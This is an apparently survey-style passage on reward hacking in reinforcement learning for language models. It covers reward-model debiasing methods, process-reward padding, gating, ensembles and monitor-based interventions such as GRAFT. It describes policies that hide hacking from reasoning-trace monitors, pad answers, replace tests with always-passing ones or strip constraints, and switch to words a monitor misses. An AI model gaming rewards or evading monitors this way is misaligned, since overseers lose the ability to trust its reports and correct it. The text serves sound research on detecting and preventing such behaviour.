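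If hacks increased in proportion to those signs, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones would have risen from 11 to 46, about fourfold. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary of the traces would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although both runs were small. Hiding the trace from the scorer may not remove all the pressure on it, because *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that training on outputs alone can still make traces less revealing.

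## Removing surface features from the reward model

Length balancing and counterfactual augmentation are meant to keep a reward model from learning a preference for length or wording. If a trained reward model already has such a preference, the developer can correct its scores or change its internal activations. Because the score is a single number that combines the effects of reasoning and surface features, every correction requires an assumption about how to separate them.

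### Subtracting what length predicts

The simplest correction is a fixed length penalty, which changes the reward r to r − α × length. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested one with α = 0.001 per character, so an answer loses one point for every 1,000 characters. The developer has to guess α, and the penalty is the same whether the reward model favours length strongly or not at all.

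*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of length from the scores themselves. It fits a smooth curve f to the rewards of many answers, so that f(length) is roughly the average reward of answers of about that length, and then subtracts it:

corrected score = r − f(length)

Suppose answers of 800 characters score 2.0 on average and answers of 1,600 characters score 2.6. If we subtract the average score for each length, an 800-character answer that scored 2.2 drops to 0.2 and a 1,600-character answer that scored 2.4 drops to −0.2, so the shorter answer now ranks first.

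The method assumes that true quality does not vary with length. If it does, the curve also reflects differences in quality, and subtracting it removes them. For example, a reward model might correctly give 1 to every complete proof and 0 to every proof that omits a case. If the complete proofs all have 900 tokens and the others all have 600, the curve passes through 1 at 900 tokens and 0 at 600, so subtracting it leaves every proof with a score of zero.

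The curve can also overcorrect. Shinoda and colleagues applied it to FsfairX, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and tested the corrected model on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% on the Hard pairs, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, but fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the Easy pairs, where the correct answer is more elaborate. The correction replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias toward plain ones, and overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

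Lamparth and colleagues report a failure that is harder to notice. They had five reward models choose among 64 answers to each prompt. The correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all the chat prompts were pooled, but increased it from 0.103 to 0.116 among answers to the same prompt. On grade-school mathematics problems, the correlation within each question rose from 0.076 to 0.096, and the accuracy of the chosen solutions fell from 62.1% to 61.2%.

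After correction, all five models favoured longer solutions to the mathematics problems, probably because the curve mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. Hard problems tend to produce long solutions and low scores, so the pooled curve slopes downward. Subtracting it then raises the scores of longer solutions to every question, even if the reward model had ignored length when scoring answers to the same question. A developer who plans to use GRPO should therefore fit the curve after subtracting each question's average score and average length.

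### ODIN and the information in length

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality while the reward model trains. The network has two output heads, and the sum of their scores predicts which answer people preferred. Extra terms in the loss push the length head's score to correlate with answer length and the quality head's score to be uncorrelated with it. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses the quality head's score as the reward.

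According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, the quality head's correlation with length fell to nearly zero with little loss of accuracy, and policies trained on it scored better than ordinary ones at the same answer length. A later comparison in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) was less favourable. GPT-4o preferred the ODIN policy's answers 28% of the time and those of a policy trained on an uncorrected reward model 31% of the time. That comparison matched the policies by training step rather than answer length, and the ODIN policy's answers were shorter, at 206 tokens against 261.

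ODIN treats anything that correlates with length as unwanted, but some questions need a long answer. Bu and colleagues tested such prompts, where annotators preferred the longer response, and found that both the two-head method and length balancing more than doubled the failure rate.

Subtracting a length term from the finished score did less harm in tests by Shinoda and colleagues. When the preferred answer in a RewardBench pair was longer, FsfairX's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 93.5% with either the fixed penalty or the curve. When it was shorter, accuracy rose from 77.9% to about 85% or 86%. Whether a correction helps overall therefore depends on how many of the training questions call for detail.

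Bu and colleagues proposed keeping the length head and letting the network learn how much weight to give it for each prompt. GPT-4o preferred the resulting policy's answers 37% of the time and the uncorrected policy's 28% of the time, and the resulting policy's answers were still shorter, at 228 tokens. This was a single training run, but it suggests that discarding length entirely had removed something useful.

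In reasoning traces, brevity may instead be a sign of correctness, since wrong traces were longer than correct ones in *ShorterBetter*. If so, making the reward model neutral about length could lower its accuracy.

### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues correct the network's activations, the list of numbers h from which the final layer computes the reward. To find how a reward model represents verbosity, they feed it concise and verbose correct solutions to the same problems and average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction p. When the reward model scores a new answer, they replace h with

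h′ = h − α(p·h)p

The term p·h measures how far the activations extend along the direction, and setting α = 1 removes that part completely. For example, if α = 1, h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The method requires only a small set of contrasting examples and no retraining.

The method assumes that the bias lies mostly along one direction and that this direction carries nothing useful. The second assumption can fail. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether the label that earned the highest reward tracked correctness. With Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. With Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation started at 0.35. Removal at half strength left it unchanged, but full removal cut it to 0.13, so the confidence directions in that model evidently carried information about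 correctness.

### Biases that remained after correction

The table compares the five reward models before and after Fein and colleagues removed the directions for each bias. Losses are in percentage points, and a negative loss means accuracy was higher with the verbose or hedged answer. Position spread is the standard deviation of accuracy as the correct option moves from A to D. The last column covers questions the reward model got right until the user suggested a wrong answer. The hedging figures are averages over four datasets, and the rest come from grade-school mathematics.

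| Reward model | Loss if correct answer is verbose | Loss if correct answer is hedged | Position spread | Switches to user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | −34.2 → −0.8 | 9.4 → −3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 | 86.9% → 78.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 11.8 → 3.0 | 30.6 → −1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 | 59.6% → 42.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13.9 → 3.1 | 23.1 → 1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 25.2% → 22.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 25.0 → 6.4 | 22.6 → 0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 75.6% → 88.7% |
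| Skywork-Llama-8B | 7.5 → 5.5 | 27.1 → 0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 51.0% → 46.9% |

The correction almost eliminated the penalty for hedging. The four newer models still lost between 3.0 and 6.4 points on verbose answers, and Skywork-Llama-8B's improvement was not statistically significant. DeBERTa no longer favoured verbose answers, but its accuracy on them fell to 46.6%, below chance, because it could not judge the mathematics even before the correction. Position bias fell sharply only in DeBERTa.

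Sycophancy was hard to correct. After the correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B switched to the user's wrong answer more often. On questions it had got wrong by itself, a correct suggestion led it to the right answer 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement with the user shares a direction with useful signals, so removing that direction damages those signals too.

They offer no correction for another bias, toward the style of particular language models. For each answer, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

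Removing the length direction had little effect on general accuracy, lowering the average on RewardBench 2 by 0.8 points. It did not always make scores less dependent on length. On that benchmark, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.369 to 0.441 for AllenAI-Llama-8B.

When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each grade-school problem, removing the length direction cut the average within-question correlation between score and length from 0.076 to 0.007. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points because their scores had depended very little on length in these solutions.

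### Setting selected neurons to their medians

Shinoda and colleagues intervene on individual neurons throughout the network. Using 500 benchmark examples, they correlate each neuron's activity with five surface features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and the share of words repeated from the question. For each feature, they select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores an answer, they fix those neurons at their median values, m\*. The comparison between answers x₁ and x₂ becomes

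r(x₁, m\*) − r(x₂, m\*)

Two answers that differ in length now produce the same activity in the selected neurons, so those neurons cannot contribute to the difference in reward. The method assumes that these neurons encode little besides the surface feature, and the network can still represent length in other neurons.

The paper reports that this avoids the usual trade-off, in which accuracy rises on pairs with a shorter preferred answer and falls on pairs with a longer one. With FsfairX, the intervention had little effect on either group. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter preferred answer rose by 0.1 points, and accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard pairs fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The search for the best settings had selected only about 1,900 of the model's 2.2 million neurons. With GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the search selected about 21,000 of 1.2 million neurons, and accuracy on the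 Hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%.

Training a policy on the corrected scores produced larger differences. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 chat prompts, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct directly on those pairs. A language model then compared the trained policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Scores used for labelling | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Mean length in characters |
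|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| Fixed length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| Fitted length curve | 47.1% | 43.1% | 1,929 |
| Neurons at their medians | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |

Fixing the neurons raised both the plain and the adjusted win rates but barely shortened the answers. Both kinds of length subtraction shortened the answers by about a fifth and raised the adjusted win rate more, but they lowered the plain win rate. A developer who mainly wants shorter answers would still do better with length subtraction.

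### Causal Reward Adjustment

Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, apply a formula from causal inference to PRMs. Let X be the reasoning, Y its correctness label and Z a feature, such as a stock phrase, that has no bearing on correctness. If Z influences both how solutions are written and how annotators label them, it is a confounder, a common cause that makes X and Y correlate for reasons other than soundness. A PRM trained on such data learns

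E[Y | X] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z | X)

The weight P(Z = z | X) depends on whether this particular text contains the feature. Backdoor adjustment replaces it with the feature's overall frequency:

E[Y | do(X)] = Σ_z E[Y | X, Z = z] × P(Z = z)

The adjusted score is the average of the scores that the same reasoning would get at each level of the feature, weighted by how common each level is across the whole dataset. The notation do(X) means setting the reasoning to X, as in an experiment, rather than observing it.

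The procedure has three stages:

1. Song and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder for each layer of the PRM, using about 190,000 reasoning steps.
2. They label the steps that are wrong but score highly, and compare them with all other steps. A feature counts as a confounder if its average activity differs clearly between the groups, with a t-statistic above 4 in size.
3. When the PRM scores a new step, they set the confounding features to each of several typical levels, rebuild the activations, record the resulting scores and take the weighted average.

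Suppose a feature that responds to "clearly" is low in 70% of steps and high in 30%. A false step that contains the word scores 0.90 as written and would score 0.40 with the feature low, so its adjusted score is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.90, or 0.55. A sound step without the word scores 0.70 as written and would score 0.95 with the feature high, so its adjusted score is 0.775. The adjustment reverses the original ranking and puts the sound step above the false one.

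Song and colleagues used the adjusted scores to guide beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the highest-scoring ones. They tested Math-Shepherd's PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with three policies each. On the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose in all six combinations, by 3.3 to 3.6 points with Math-Shepherd's PRM and by 2.0 to 2.5 with Qwen's. On grade-school problems, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points.

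Changing the selected features lowered the scores of wrong but highly rated steps by about 0.04 on average and had little effect on other steps, while changing randomly chosen features left the scores almost unchanged. Dontsov and colleagues did not run such a test on the formatting features they found in Qwen's PRM. The correction is small, though. In one published example, the PRM gives 0.973 to a step that requires a number to be both at least 5 and at most −5. A reduction of 0.04 would leave that step at about 0.93, although it could change the order of two candidates with close scores.

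The causal interpretation is less well supported than the accuracy results. A text determines which features it contains, so no dataset can show the same text both with and without a phrase. To supply the missing cases, Song and colleagues edit activations and record the PRM's output. The adjusted score therefore averages the PRM's own outputs, including any errors unrelated to the selected features, and does not estimate whether the step is correct.

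The t-test can also select features that are not stylistic. A feature that represents a difficult kind of algebra would pass if the PRM often overrated that algebra. Song and colleagues note that their autoencoder features include symbolic computations and logical substeps as well as spurious patterns. Averaging over a mathematical feature hides content that the PRM may need, but the rise in accuracy suggests that the selected features had been misleading on balance.

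### Which corrections were tested on reasoning

| Correction | Tests on mathematical solutions | Tests on chat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted length curve | Choosing among 64 solutions | Choosing among 64 answers, training on labelled pairs |
| ODIN | None | Reinforcement learning |
| Removing a direction | Scoring pairs, choosing among 64 solutions | Choosing among 64 answers |
| Neurons at their medians | Only as part of general benchmarks | Training on labelled pairs |
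| Causal Reward Adjustment | Beam search | None |

None of the mathematics tests trained a policy on the corrected scores. Selection and beam search only choose from the outputs of an unchanged policy, whereas reinforcement learning could train the policy to exploit flaws that the correction missed. The solutions also came from ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the results may not carry over to the much longer traces of reasoning models.

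### Reward bias substitution

Even a correction that works as intended leaves the reward model's other flaws in place, and the policy keeps training against them. Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one surface feature can therefore shift the policy toward another, and they call this shift reward bias substitution. It happens only if the reward model also favours the second feature and the two features are correlated in the policy's answers. Developers will miss the shift if they check only on fixed text.

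Their proof uses a simple case in which the reward is the sum of three standardised quantities: length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters to the developer. With a KL penalty of strength β, training changes the average of each quantity j by

(ρ(j, length) + ρ(j, confidence) + ρ(j, quality)) / β

where ρ is the correlation in the starting policy's answers, and the correlation of a quantity with itself is 1. Removing length from the reward deletes the first term.

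Suppose β is 1, length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5 (shorter answers tend to be more confident), and confidence is unrelated to quality. Before the correction, training raises confidence by −0.5 + 1, or 0.5. After the correction, it raises confidence by 1. The reward for confidence is the same as before, but the reward for length no longer offsets part of its effect. If longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, the correction reduces the gain in quality from 1.5 to 1.

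These outcomes depend on correlations in the starting policy's answers, which a benchmark built from other text does not contain. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting policies for which the same reward model and correction give identical benchmark results. Quality improves with two of the policies, but with one of them confidence also shifts. Quality falls with the other two, and again confidence shifts with only one. No score computed on the benchmark text can distinguish these four cases, even if it uses the true quality of every answer.

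To test for substitution in practice, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on chat prompts for 600 steps. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. The table gives averages over four runs for each penalty size.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Mean tokens | Stated confidence | Accuracy on factual questions | Accuracy on multiple choice | Drops a right answer when challenged |
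|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 204 | 0.80 | 56% | 61% | 58% |
| 4 | 188 | 0.82 | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| 8 | 170 | 0.84 | 41% | 62% | 60% |

With the larger length penalty, the policy became more confident and less accurate on factual questions. The penalty plausibly discouraged hedging, which takes extra words and which this reward model already penalised heavily in the audit by Fein and colleagues. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed near their starting values, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

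These results are good evidence that the penalty did harm, but weaker evidence that the policy shifted toward confident answers. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure how strongly the reward for the trained policy's answers depended on confidence, or whether the policy refused more questions. A heavy length penalty could also have damaged factual answers directly. The runs varied widely, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for factual accuracy at the larger penalty.

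The evidence for a shift toward sycophancy is weaker still. In 14,375 responses to posts by Reddit users whom others had judged to be at fault, responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjustment for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. But when the same models gave a separate verdict on who was at fault, the verdict was not reliably associated with length. Sycophancy also did not change significantly in the GRPO runs.

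One reply to the objection is that substitution might not occur, and a developer can measure whether it does. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can distinguish the four outcomes by comparing policies optimised with and without the correction, and measuring both true quality and the other surface features in their answers. They recommend using a short training run or best-of-n selection with at least two different starting policies, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy.

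Varying the strength of the correction helps diagnose a loss of quality. If removing half of the length term improves quality but removing all of it does not, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction was probably removing useful information.

Developers can also correct for several features at once. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, hedging, position and confidence together, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point. But this corrects only for the features that were removed, and a policy could still shift toward one that nobody measured.

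The reply is strongest for mathematics, where the developer can use an answer key to check directly whether a correction has made the policy less accurate. In chat, the developer usually has to estimate quality with another model, which may share the bias. Even in mathematics, checking answers would not reveal a shift toward unsound reasoning that still reaches the right answer.

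## Limiting what a policy gains from a flawed score

A reward model corrected for length or wording still has errors that a policy can exploit. Developers can also change how training uses the score, so that the policy gains less from each error.

### Clipping and differencing step scores

When Gao and colleagues rewarded a policy with the sum of its step scores, it padded its answers with one-word steps. They proposed two ways to remove that incentive. Clipping sets a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

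min(r − η, 0)

so a step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it loses reward. Differencing replaces each step's score with that score minus the next one. The last step gets zero, because the answer check already covers it, and the step before it keeps its own score.

The table applies both methods to the invented four-step trace used earlier, with η = 0.8. A step's credit is again the sum of the rewards from that step onward.

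| Step | Score | Clipped reward | Clipped credit | Differenced reward | Differenced credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 (error) | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |

With differencing, the later scores cancel, and each step before the last gets its own score as credit. Adding three restatements after the error leaves the faulty step's credit at 0.3, whereas plain summing raised it from 1.00 to 3.85. With clipping, a restatement that scores 0.95 adds nothing and one that scores below 0.8 reduces the policy's total reward, so clipping favours traces with fewer steps.

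Neither method makes the PRM more accurate. The PRM scored the empty heading "Understand pattern" 0.98, so under differencing that heading would still get more credit than a useful step scored 0.7.

The results for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on the MATH test set show how much the methods helped. Every run included the answer check. The normalised run rescaled the step scores in a standard way but did not limit their sum.

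| Step scores added to the answer check | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Normalised, after two passes through the data | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Normalised, after five passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Clipped | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Differenced | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Clipped, then differenced | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Clipping and differencing prevented the collapse but improved little on the answer check alone. Gao and colleagues also found that two common remedies, a fixed penalty per step and dividing by length, could still leave a repetitive solution with a higher score than a correct one.

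### Shaping that leaves the best answer unchanged

Reward shaping adds a guiding reward to the one the developer ultimately cares about, but the extra reward can change which answer scores best. *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) adapts two methods that provably avoid this when an answer check supplies the main reward.

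The simpler method subtracts the trace's mean step score from every step. If three steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the shaped rewards are 0.3, 0 and −0.3, which sum to zero. Adding a fourth step that scores 0.95 would change the individual rewards but not their sum. A trace's total reward therefore equals its reward from the answer check, so padding cannot give a trace with a wrong answer a higher total than one with a right answer.

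The step scores still affect how much credit each step gets. But if an algorithm gives the whole answer a single reward equal to the sum, as many GRPO setups do, the step scores cancel and the PRM has no effect.

The other method, ADOPS, changes the step scores only where they would alter the ranking. It keeps a wrong trace's total just below that of the best right trace and raises the total of any right trace that falls short.

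Forbes and colleagues tested the methods on VersaPRM, an existing dataset of about 84,000 traces for 5,750 questions, with each step labelled 1 or −1. For each question, they checked which traces had the highest total reward. A false positive is a wrong trace with the highest total, and a false negative is a correct trace with a lower total.

| Reward | False positives | False negatives | Total |
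|---|---|---|---|
| Original step labels plus answer check | 3.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% |
| Differenced | 13.5% | 0.6% | 14.1% |
| Mean subtracted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This analysis used recorded traces, and Forbes and colleagues did not train a policy. The zeros follow from the algebra, so they confirm that the methods behave as their formulas imply, but they don't show that a policy learns better with them.

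The 48.0% figure also overstates how often the original reward favoured wrong answers. A right trace counts as a false negative even if the only traces that beat it were also right, for example because they had more steps labelled 1. Differencing produced more false positives than the original reward, probably because it reduces the step total to the first step's label, which leaves many traces tied for the top score.

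### Counting reasoning only when the answer is right

Gating uses the PRM's score only for answers that have passed a rule-based check. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first published as Posterior-GRPO, applies gating to programming. A response earns 1 for the correct format and 1 if its code passes every test. It also earns a score between 0 and 1 for its reasoning, but only if the code passes.

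Without the gate, a failing program with a perfect reasoning score earns 2 points, as much as a working program with a reasoning score of zero. With the gate, the failing program earns at most 1 and a working one in the correct format earns at least 2. The gate also lets training distinguish between answers in a group when all of them are right, as the Thinking Reward Model and *PAPO* did.

In an experiment over the first 500 training steps, adding the reasoning score without a gate raised that score to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps, while programming performance stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the reasoning score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict gate.

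| Policy and benchmarks | Untrained | Rule-based reward only | With gated reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, programming | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 30.7% | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 24.5% | 48.0% | 51.5% |

The programming results are stronger evidence than the mathematics results, because almost two-thirds of the mathematics gain over the rule-based reward comes from solving two more of the 30 problems on AIME 2024.

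The gated reward model picked the sound reasoning only 62.6% of the time on 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning that Fan and colleagues had checked by hand. It was trained on reasoning that a language model had deliberately improved or damaged, and such editing can leave traces in the wording. A version trained on text from two language models scored only 55.3%. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to noisier data, but the same model produced the test pairs and all the training text for the better version, so familiarity with that model's style may explain part of the difference.

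Gating cannot help where no rule can check the result, as with an essay or most proofs. An LLM judge could serve as the gate, but the policy could then learn to fool it. Padding can still raise the score of a right answer, as with *PAPO*. If every answer to a hard question fails, the reasoning score never applies, even to a trace that was nearly right.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

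Several reward models may be harder to exploit than one. If one of four models overrates a phrase by 0.4 and the others score it correctly, their average overrates it by 0.1. Averaging doesn't reduce the error if all four overrate the phrase by 0.4.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges,

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

where J is the actual number and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With ρ at 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No panel with that correlation can be worth more than two.

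Disagreement between judges is a poor way to detect errors in their scores, because it measures only the errors that differ from judge to judge, which averaging already reduces, and misses the ones they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If an answer's true quality were 0.4 higher and the shared error 0.4 lower, every judge would give the same score as before. Detecting the error requires outside evidence, such as an answer key. A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute, because its own mistakes will look like an error that all the other judges share.

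They also bound how far the average score can overstate the quality of the best-scoring answer out of K. The part of the bound that depends on K grows in proportion to √log K, so going from 16 answers to 1,024 raises it by 58%. The bound assumes the judges' errors stay as well behaved as they were at calibration. Reinforcement learning can break that assumption, because the policy learns to write answers the judges overrate.

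Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw this happen on grade-school mathematics. Their policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, was its own judge. Its reward was the log-probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result with true answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell sharply. The traces had become full of phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

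Averaging this judge with three fixed ones from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families made the reward curve smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, as the policy arrived at formulaic reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

Giving the judge the correct answers to a few training questions worked better. With answers to 10% of the questions, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. But the policy could already solve most of these problems, so the result may not carry over to harder ones. A similar mixture did not reliably help in Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM runs.

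### Retraining the reward model during the run

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's outputs move away from the text the reward model was trained on. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) shows this for a model that acts in an environment over many steps. With a process reward model (PRM) trained on 10,000 recorded attempts, the process reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The paper's main procedure used 70,000 attempts and trained a new PRM after each round of policy training.

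Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much such retraining helps. They ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a policy, with a larger reward model standing in for human labellers. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setting.

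Training the reward model on preference data from every round worked much better than using only the latest round's data. A reward model trained only on recent outputs may lose what it learned from earlier ones. Restarting each round from the original policy was also safer than continuing from the latest policy, because policies trained continuously often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. These experiments used chat instructions and a policy of only 410 million parameters, so they are indirect evidence about reasoning.

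For reasoning, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, update the reward model at every training step. It sees a reference answer, and it learns from pairs made as follows:

- The preferred solution is one of the policy's own that a rule-based checker accepts. In their test, 96% of the solutions that the checker accepted were right, although it recognised only 63% of all the right ones.
- The rejected solution is a correct one that another language model has rewritten to reach a wrong answer.

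Hong and colleagues report that this prevented reward hacking and raised average accuracy by 0.54 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. That gain is small, and their training pairs leave two gaps. The rejected examples are full solutions with an inserted error, so the training data never includes a trick such as a lone "{" labelled as wrong. The method also skips any question for which the policy has no accepted solution, and Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited their judges on such hard questions.

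*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) alternates between training the PRM and the policy on the same fresh outputs, and argues that this keeps the step scores calibrated to the policy's current outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) instead keeps an imperfect verifier fixed and uses audits of it to correct the training signal. This correction reversed the trend in a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell.

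### Deleting what the policy learned from bad answers

A developer who can detect some reward hacking will usually penalise it, but a penalty also rewards hacking that goes undetected. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, propose a method called GRAFT that uses the detector, or monitor, without changing the reward:

1. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, called the retain adapter and the forget adapter.
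2. The policy writes its answers with both adapters switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an answer as a hack, training updates only the forget adapter, at double strength. Other answers update both adapters.
4. Alongside this, the retain adapter trains alone on separate tasks that do not allow the hack.
5. After training, they delete the forget adapter.

The policy has nothing to gain from evading the monitor, because a flagged answer keeps its full reward.

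One of the small test environments rewards a surface feature. The policy answers simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and earns a bonus for each use of "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detects all of these words except "indeed". Trained with a penalty for flagged answers, a 135-million-parameter policy learned to say "indeed" consistently. Across six small test environments, GRAFT left less hacking than any other method tested and still improved performance on the intended task.

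The main experiment used Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy also returned the code that tested its answer. The policy could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing a constraint from the test, or substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught only the always-passing tests. With a penalty, the policy stopped using those but removed a constraint in about 26% of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have thought this policy was honest.

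With GRAFT, the policy used always-passing tests in up to 38% of its answers during training. After Ward and colleagues deleted the forget adapter, hacking of all kinds fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training on a version that did not allow cheating. When they instead trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, about 22% of answers still cheated, so the drop to nearly zero depended on directing the updates.

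This also prevented the undetected hacks. In the arithmetic runs, other hacks had little advantage and never spread because the policy already earned full reward through the hack that the monitor could detect. That does not explain the result in the small environments where undetected hacks appeared throughout training. There, the forget adapter may have absorbed what the different hacks had in common, but Ward and colleagues call their evidence for this weak.

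Another experiment applied the method to ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model on coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When explicitly prompted to cheat, the trained model did so on none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without such a prompt, most methods produced little hacking and the comparison was unclear.

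The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and covered only single responses. Their monitors were simple rules with known blind spots rather than LLM judges, and Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to fail. The method can also fail completely if every answer becomes a hack, because training then has no honest answers to reinforce. Removing the forget adapter also removes any useful skills stored in it.

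A monitor for reasoning traces would also have to detect when length or confident wording had led to undeserved reward, which is harder than detecting a replaced test. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a variant that needs no labelled hacks, but it suppressed about 63% of hacking, less than the versions with labels.

### Which uses of a monitor worked

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares ways of using monitors in coding, medical chat and biography writing. Some monitors were LLM judges, and others were probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations.

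A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Monitors with random errors did better than realistic ones of similar accuracy, because random errors give the policy no pattern to learn. More capable judges generally worked better, though asking a judge to reason first had mixed results. Strategies that a policy learned against one judge also tended to work on others, as expected from the analysis of shared errors.

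Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop the hacking, while penalties that dominated the reward encouraged evasion. When probes flagged answers, discarding those answers was safer than penalising them. Lowering a monitor's threshold to catch more hacks generally helped, even though it raised more false alarms. Including easier problems that the policy could solve without hacking also generally helped.

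Combining these choices reduced hacking in the medical and biography tasks, but no method eliminated it without reducing performance. All the experiments used one 4-billion-parameter model that answered without a chain of thought, so they do not show how monitoring would affect written reasoning.

### What to check before, during and after a run

Before training, the developer should find out how much of the task a rule can check. If a rule covers every question, the safest use of a learned score is behind a gate or as a filter. If a rule covers only some questions, the developer should keep some of those out of training and use them to detect when the reward goes wrong.

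The next step is to test the complete reward, including the aggregation rule, on samples from the policy itself. An exposure audit like the one Lyu and colleagues used can show which known tricks the policy already uses often enough to matter. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) likewise audits verifiers for gaps before training. Each of its seven flawed verifiers corrupts one stage of the reward, for example by checking only outcomes or applying an outdated policy, so they form a useful list of places to look for gaps.

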